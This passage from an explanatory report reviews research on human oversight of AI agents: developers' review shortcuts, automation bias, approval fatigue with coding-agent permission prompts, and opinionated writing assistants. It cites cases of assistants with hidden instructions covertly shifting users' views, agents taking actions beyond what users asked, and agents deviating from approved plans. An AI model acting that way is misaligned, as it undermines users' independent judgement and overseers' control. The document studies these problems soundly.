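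Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Time spent on a task was a clearer sign of whether they had caught the defect. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

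Programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their results for the first three. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Seeing a visible failure may also have helped, but the effect seemed to fade after one correct task.

These rates are not a reliable guide to everyday work. Four of every six solutions contained a fault, far more than a programmer would expect from a good agent, which should have made participants more suspicious than usual. But nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. More generally, the study found that reviewing silent faults is very different from reviewing visible ones, and that confidence does not indicate which kind a reviewer is facing.

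### Plans and tests as substitutes for reading

Experienced developers use some of the same shortcuts in their jobs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 people who regularly use coding agents at work and described four rules of thumb for reviewing what the agents produce:

1. If the agent's plan looks right, assume that the work follows it. One developer reads the plan and the result and ignores everything in between.
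2. If the code passes its tests, assume that it is correct. Test results are much quicker to review than code.
3. Glance over the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of the changes, and assume that anything seriously wrong will stand out.
4. In an unfamiliar area, trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

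Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents write, not as laziness. Some of them are sensible in the right conditions. Passing the tests, for example, is good evidence if the tests cover everything the program must do, and several developers said that this rule was only as good as the tests. In the silent-defect study, where the tests were incomplete, programmers missed most of the faults even though they had been warned.

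Relying on the plan is riskier because the agent may not follow it. The treasurer's agent could propose to "extend the total to include row 41" and then write a formula that includes row 41 but leaves out row 2. If she read only the plan, which is sound, she would miss the error in the formula.

The fourth rule removes human judgement where the developer is least able to judge. In one variant, the developer relies on a second AI instead, giving two agents the same prompt and having more confidence in the answer if they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, but it is weaker than it appears if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, compared with 0.41 between human errors and a model's. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with the help of two AI systems abandoned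 correct answers much more often than usual when both systems agreed on a wrong one.

Interviews with 17 people, 12 of them at one large technology company, cannot show how common these habits are, and not everyone interviewed had them. One developer reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only have to work in a demonstration. Developers scrutinized the code more when more was at stake, which is reasonable as long as they judge the stakes correctly.

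### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching an agent work can also distract people from what surrounds it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using *dark patterns*, web designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on eight others. On the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause, let it continue or reject what it was doing.

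Supervision reduced the number of people who fell for the manipulation. Avoidance was higher under supervision for ten of the study's 16 dark patterns, the same for four and lower for two. The paper's text gives 14 improvements, apparently by counting the ties. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for boxes ticked by default, but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that force visitors to register.

People often avoided the manipulation without recognising it. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided whatever the terms contained. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they said no 66% of the time after supervising the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. Several had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent chose. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see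 other ones," and another later realised that the rubbish bags the agent had picked might be too small.

Tang and colleagues call this *attentional tunneling*. It could happen to the treasurer too. If her agent highlights the total in row 42, she may check that formula carefully and miss a duplicated invoice in row 17 that she would have seen had she read down the column. Missing the invoice wouldn't lower her catch rate for the agent's proposals, because the agent never mentioned it.

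The benefit of supervision is less certain than it appears from the percentages. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition. Some of the improvement is also due to Operator itself, which the researchers chose because it avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested. And participants lost nothing by rejecting its actions, whereas a real shopper who stops the agent still has to buy the rubbish bags.

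### Automation bias

Psychologists had found similar problems in simulated cockpits by the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who didn't, which is an *error of omission*. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though other instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted it, which is an *error of commission*. The treasurer who overlooks row 17 makes the first kind of error, and one who applies a wrong formula makes the second.

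Experts can also be misled by bad proposals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The same paper cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If that result is general, improving an agent reduces the number of bad proposals but also lowers the share of them that people catch.

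More recently, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Accurate AI answers raised people's scores on reasoning problems, and faulty ones lowered them. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in one experiment with 450 people, small payments for correct answers and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. So some of the problem is effort, which incentives can change, but people given both the payments and the feedback still accepted most of the faulty advice.

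### Algorithm aversion

Other experiments found the opposite error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

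In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its output, even slightly, and the size of the change allowed made little difference. They seem to have wanted some control, but not much. Being able to edit a suggestion-only agent's proposals may likewise lead people to accept ones they would otherwise refuse. That reduces under-reliance when the proposals are good, but a token edit may also make people comfortable with a proposal they should have rejected.

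People aren't usually averse to AI advice, and some studies find *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice from a machine than to the same advice from a person. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants adopted an AI adviser's position 83% of the time and a human adviser's position 65% of the time. The AI may have argued better, so this doesn't show that participants preferred its advice because it came from an AI.

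### What a human filter costs

Refusing good advice can be expensive. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tried to measure the expense in a bargaining game. Groups of three people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two would decide privately whether to accept. The 243 participants each played three games, with a different form of help in each:

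- An *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could submit, change or ignore.
- A *coach* commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not change or veto it.

All three used the same Google model, and players decided on each turn whether to use it. The advisor and the coach are both suggestion-only agents. The advisor offers staged changes, and the coach comments on the user's own work.

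When players asked the advisor for an offer, they submitted it unchanged 70.6% of the time. After hearing from the coach, 69.5% of users kept their own offer. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their original decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. The coach may sometimes have agreed with the user's draft, but these results suggest that people tend to keep whichever version comes first. If so, the same person could over-rely on an agent that drafts and under-rely on one that comments, even if they trust both equally.

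Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its members' gains from trading, as a share of the maximum possible. Groups without AI in an earlier study had scored 0.537. Access to the advisor raised the score by an estimated 0.006, the coach by 0.026 and the delegate by 0.084. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% the delegate. One participant who preferred the advisor liked having "full control".

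The researchers conclude that people act as a "human filter" that removes much of the value of the AI's proposals. On the raw estimates, keeping the filter cost groups about 8% of the maximum gain, which is the difference between the delegate and the advisor. There are several reasons to doubt that the cost was so large:

- The delegate's advantage over groups without AI is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for having tested three kinds of help (p = 0.10).
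- Groups with the delegate scored about 0.62, but in simulations, groups made up entirely of AI agents scored only 0.595. People used the delegate for about half their offers, so it is hard to see how partial use could do better than full use, except by luck.
- Accepted offers that players had made with the advisor's help created almost as much value (3.20 points on average) as those that the delegate made (3.29), and there were about as many of them. Most of the gap came from offers that players made without any help, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the advisor games.

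Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved the quality of trading for everyone, but acknowledge that the players who chose not to use the delegate may have been the skilled ones. Either way, players' editing of the advisor's offers explains little of the difference. The advisor also took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to reply, which left players less time to consider its advice.

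The experiment estimates the equivalent of what Ana loses by refusing 12 good changes, but not what she saves by refusing 8 bad ones. The model was better than most players and the researchers planted no bad offers, so players had few bad proposals to reject, and reviewing them could mainly lower their scores. The scores may also overstate the loss, because players tended to make smaller and more even trades than the AI proposed, and in a lasting relationship a reputation for fairness can be worth more than a few chips.

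### Why both errors are real

Automation bias and algorithm aversion arise under different conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes. When programmers missed a silent defect, however, the code had passed its checks and no warning pointed to the mistake. People can therefore trust an agent too much when its errors stay hidden and too little when its errors are obvious, even if the agent with obvious errors is better.

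How well people judge an AI's proposals also depends on their skill. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI's help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much, so an average over all the teams would describe neither group well.

Over-reliance and under-reliance also coexist for a more basic reason, which is that both depend on how willing someone is to accept proposals and, separately, on how well they can tell good ones from bad. Suppose someone warns Ben that he is too trusting, and he begins to refuse half of all proposals, good and bad alike. He now accepts 45 good ones and 5 bad ones. His over-reliance falls from 8 cases to 5, but his under-reliance rises from 18 to 45. Warnings, reassurance and a reputation for accuracy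 can all change his willingness to accept proposals, but he will make fewer errors of both kinds only if he gets better at judging them.

Jones and colleagues tested whether people improve with practice. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong one with others. The researchers then measured how often the AI persuaded participants in the fifth conversation.

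When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them, so four conversations had not taught participants to distrust an AI that was wrong every time. The quality of the arguments didn't help them much either. In the first experiment, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%), although participants had been least sure of themselves on these questions.

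Unlike most agents, the AI had instructions to persuade, and five conversations gave people little time to learn. But the result fits the silent-defect study, in which programmers caught more faults after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. The treasurer seldom gets such feedback. She may not discover that she applied a wrong formula until the accounts fail to balance at the end of the year, and she may never discover that she refused a correct one.

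## Approval fatigue

Premise 4 is that people keep scrutinizing proposals even after reviewing many of them. Most of the experiments on whether people can tell good proposals from bad involved a handful of decisions per person, such as six coding tasks or five conversations. An agent that asks permission for every step can make that many requests in a few minutes.

Users of coding agents commonly use the term *approval fatigue*. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, requires approval in manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

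### Other reasons for a careless-looking click

Suppose the treasurer has given her agent write access, and it asks permission for each step. The first 199 requests are to format cells and update totals. The 200th is to delete a folder of last year's receipts, and she clicks "allow" out of habit.

Approval fatigue occurs when a person approves a request she would have refused on her first morning with the agent, because the requests were so alike that she stopped reading them. A mistaken approval can also have other causes. She may simply have been tired late in the evening, and would have missed a mistake in an email too. Or the request may have named the folder only by a code, so that she would not have understood it at any time of day.

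She may also have decided, sensibly, that checking is no longer worth the effort. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is bad, $h$ the harm if she allows a bad one, and $c$ the cost of checking. If checking would reveal the problem, it is worthwhile when $p\,h > c$. If none of the first $n$ requests was bad, a simple estimate of $p$ is $1/(n+2)$. If a check costs her 50p of her time and a bad edit costs £20 to fix, checking is worthwhile only while $p$ is above 2.5%, so she can reasonably stop after 38 harmless edits.

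The same record does not justify allowing the deletion unchecked. If losing the receipts would cost £2,000, she would need about 4,000 harmless requests before this reasoning let her stop checking deletions. A reviewer's trust is therefore reasonable only if she reads each request closely enough to see what kind it is, which a fatigued reviewer has stopped doing.

### Habituation and browser warnings

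Psychologists call the underlying process *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning looks similar, the person pays less attention to it. Habituation is involuntary, unlike a habit, which is a learned action such as clicking "allow" whenever a box appears.

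Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention fell within each session and over the week, and recovered only partly overnight. It fell less for warnings whose appearance changed, for instance by turning red or jiggling. Tiredness alone would not easily explain that difference, because it should reduce attention to both kinds. In a second experiment, people installing phone apps over three weeks heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was again slower when the warnings varied.

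Earlier experiments had not followed people over days or weeks. In a 2013 online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% immediately noticed when the text changed. Vance and colleagues object that earlier studies showed people far more warnings than they normally get. That criticism was fair for web browsers, but it applies less to coding agents, because a busy one can produce dozens of similar requests in an afternoon.

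The largest early field study gave a more favourable picture of users. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined 25.4 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite each warning.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
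| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, so repeated security messages do not always become useless. Chrome's identity warning was the exception, and people's responses to it are consistent with habituation. Its most common version, about a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of these warnings, and people ignored it 81.8% of the time. The version about an expired certificate made up 17.6%, and people ignored it 57.4% of the time. They also clicked through the unknown-issuer version faster, passing about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

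However, people may have learned, correctly, that the common warning was usually a false alarm. Chrome also repeated its warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who heeds the warning for one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times. Firefox would record one of two warnings ignored (50%) and Chrome nine of ten (90%), although the person behaved the same way in both browsers.

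The warning's design also mattered. Google later made the safe choice more prominent and hid the link for continuing. According to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in an experiment, and from 37% to 62% after the general release. Changing the screen would not make faulty certificates rarer, so the old design, and not just repetition, probably caused much of the earlier failure.

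Clinicians have the same problem with medical software and call it *alert fatigue*. But people can respond more as alerts accumulate. The clinical officers in Kenya did so after their managers began coaching them.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic had reported 93% in March, when it introduced auto mode, its automated reviewer. The company accepts that most requests are probably safe, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

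The approval rate alone cannot show that. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The table uses invented numbers for four reviewers who each answer 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Alert but fussy | 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
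| Inattentive | 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

Let $d$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $k$ the reviewer's catch rate, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

$$1 - \big(d\,k + (1-d)\,f\big).$$

When harmful requests are rare, $k$ hardly affects the approval rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who goes from catching no harmful requests to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. So the rise from 93% to 97% could equally mean that users became less careful or that Claude made fewer requests they disliked.

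The figure also leaves out everyone who has turned off the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Some of these users may be working in a sandbox where the agent can do little damage, while others found the requests too much trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise produce.

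In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in `setup.py`. Someone who reads such a request carefully still learns almost nothing about its effects, so more rest or fewer prompts would not help.

People who stop reviewing each approval request can still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. These users had probably shifted some of their attention from individual requests to the progress of the work.

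### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay closer attention to larger questions and don't approve everything by reflex.

But a plan contains more things to disagree with. Suppose each step in a plan has a 3% chance of being one that the user would refuse, independently of the others, and a single objectionable step is enough to reject the plan. For a plan with 16 steps, the chance of rejection is

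$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%.$$

Real plans are not made of 16 independent steps, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without any difference in attention.

People may also reject a plan only to change the order of the work or add a requirement, whereas they usually refuse a command to stop it from running. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways in which agents present approvals and finds that plans and previews of edits give the user the most information. Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least. People may therefore judge plans better because they have more information about what they are approving. To isolate the effect of attention, an experimenter would have to put the same fault in a plan and in a single request, describe it equally clearly in both, and compare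 how many people caught it.

### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use AI agents at work and a survey of other software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which is the decline that defines approval fatigue. This is probably an underestimate, because people may not notice the change or want to admit it. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

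The same survey supports the more flattering explanation, that people save their attention for what matters. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a user who has approved the same thing 20 times may have stopped thinking about it.

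Developers who carefully review their agent's code are not necessarily careful about approving its actions. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who closely reviewed most or all of their agent's code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but this difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

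### One dangerous command per session

To measure how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers have to plant requests known to be dangerous, because approval rates and surveys don't measure this. Anthropic did so in the study it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

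The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
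| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. Blocking a command whenever either the tester or auto mode objected would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognise.

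### How much of the failure was fatigue

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 mistakes, or 4%. Fatigue that built up during the session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure, although it mattered more in the longest sessions.

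Some testers may have already been habituated by approving thousands of similar prompts in their own work. Others may not have known what the command did. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them "paid developers". Neither description shows how well they understood shell commands.

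The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to fatigue either, because the testers who reach the fiftieth prompt may differ from those who stop earlier. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, or how many testers saw it early or late. Suppose half the testers are careful, catch 29% of dangerous commands and finish after 40 prompts, while the other half are hasty, catch 5% and get through 100 prompts. The average catch rate is 17% early in the sessions and 5% after 50 prompts, when only the hasty testers remain, although nobody has become less careful. Random placement would solve this problem only if the vendor also counted the testers whose sessions ended before the command was due.

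The low catch rate may also partly reflect the artificial setting, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe this effect in earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to ignore a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6%. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones may be harder to spot.

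Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

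Even so, these weaknesses could not easily account for the whole gap. If developers caught such commands three times as often in their own projects as the testers did, they would catch about 41% of them, still less than half of auto mode's rate. However, the comparison is with average reviewers. In its earlier article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

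### When bad requests are common

People caught far more in two other tests, neither a replication of Anthropic's study. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players caught 66% of the threats on average. But the game had warned them to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a developer at work may go for weeks without seeing one.

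The players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored passwords. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Its name sounds harmless, but the log above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. Misses also increased towards the end of a run, but an average run had only about ten decisions, so the clock running out is at least as likely a cause as fatigue.

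Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping, with each action described in plain language. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions.

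Some of their approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In another group, an automated reviewer handled the routine actions and referred only ten to people, including all seven that went too far. That group approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% for those who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so cutting hundreds of prompts could still help. But people can approve many unrequested actions even when they have had little time to tire of the prompts.

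These tests measured people's decisions over minutes or hours. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long-term use of AI also erodes the skills that supervision requires. Those skills would be harder to recover than attention lost to habituation. A night's sleep restores some attention to a familiar warning, but it would not help a developer who, after a year of leaving the commands to an agent, no longer recognises a dangerous one.

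## When a suggestion amounts to a decision

Premise 5 is that the choice remains the user's own. A charity's adviser might attend every board meeting but have no vote and no power to sign cheques. If the trustees have followed every recommendation for ten years, they have formally made every decision themselves, but whether they did so in practice depends on what they would have done if the advice had been different, which the minutes don't record.

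When a charity's board has accepted every recommendation from its adviser for ten years, the trustees may be judging each proposal on its merits and have an excellent adviser, or they may have stopped judging. Trustees who still judge would refuse a foolish recommendation. If they would accept anything the adviser recommended, the adviser is in effect running the charity.

The trustees have *formal authority*, because nothing happens without their consent. They also need the *practical ability to refuse*, which takes time, information and freedom from penalties. Penda's clinical officers could always leave a plan unchanged after a red alert, but once managers began ranking them by how often they did so, refusing could count against them. The trustees also need *independence of judgement*, so that their view does not simply come from the adviser. Independence is the hardest of the three to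 check, because people who have lost it may not notice. Withholding write access from an agent protects only the user's formal authority.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For about half of these writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

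People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The effects were small, but the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain them, because they went in opposite directions.

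The assistant had more effect on participants who wrote quickly, perhaps because they were paid and accepted text just to finish sooner. But it also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Few noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who agreed with the side the assistant was set up to favor said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The bias was deliberately strong, with 86% of full-sentence suggestions supporting the intended side, so an ordinary product would probably have less effect.

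A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, including some of the same researchers, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The 2,582 participants wrote about standardised testing, the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, in the first experiment, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand, which the 2023 study had not done, and again found a shift.

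Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. People who refuse every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more than most, which would make this group look less influenced than it was. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing shifted opinions less, so the information alone does not explain the effect. However, the assistant also presented its arguments at a more useful moment and fitted them to each writer's text.

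Warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift in their views. About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

A warning did help in open conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%, without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. People who saw no notice moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the notice reduced that by about 2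 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The 48% figure is higher because Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of appeal before averaging.

The two studies used different warnings, models and tasks, so comparing them cannot show why only one warning worked. Perhaps people can discount an argument someone else is making, but not one they have started to write down as their own.

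### Persuasion, anchoring and the choice of options

Suppose the treasurer has to cut £3,000 from next year's budget. Her agent could influence her in three ways, all without write access:

- **Persuasion** changes her mind with reasons. The agent argues that few people attend the youth club, and she comes to agree.
- **Anchoring** draws her judgement towards a starting point. The agent proposes taking £2,000 from staff training and she settles on £1,700, although she would have chosen £800 if she had started with a blank page.
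- **Selection** limits what she considers. The agent lists three possible cuts, none of which touches the director's travel, and she chooses carefully among the three.

She can check an argument for flaws. Anchoring is harder to detect because £1,700 feels like her own figure. If the agent has left something out, she may find nothing wrong with the items it did list.

Hidden persuasion often lacks an opportunity to work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

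Forty percent of the people who were supposed to receive the covert arguments never did, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change political opinions through passing remarks.

This is less reassuring about an agent that watches someone work, because all of its suggestions can concern the decision at hand. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of the participants. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

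The bargaining players in Zhu and colleagues' experiment tended to keep whichever version of an offer came first, which is some evidence of anchoring. But people who form a view first can still be swayed by an AI. In an experiment described in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. Their first answers could not have been anchored on the AI's, so they were probably deferring to it. Deferring to a second opinion is often sensible, but here it meant adopting some of the AI's bias.

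### Writers who react to suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about selection. In the study, 19 people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, then watched a replay of each session and described what they had been thinking. The paper also analyses 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so that analysis explains the experiment's result in more detail but does not independently confirm it.

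People normally begin writing by searching their memory for something to say. When a suggestion appeared after a second or two, the writers in this study stopped searching, read it and asked themselves whether they agreed, which is much easier than working out what they think. If they accepted the suggestion, they often reworded it or added an experience of their own, which kept the assistant's idea but made it feel like theirs. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because "they weren't wrong".

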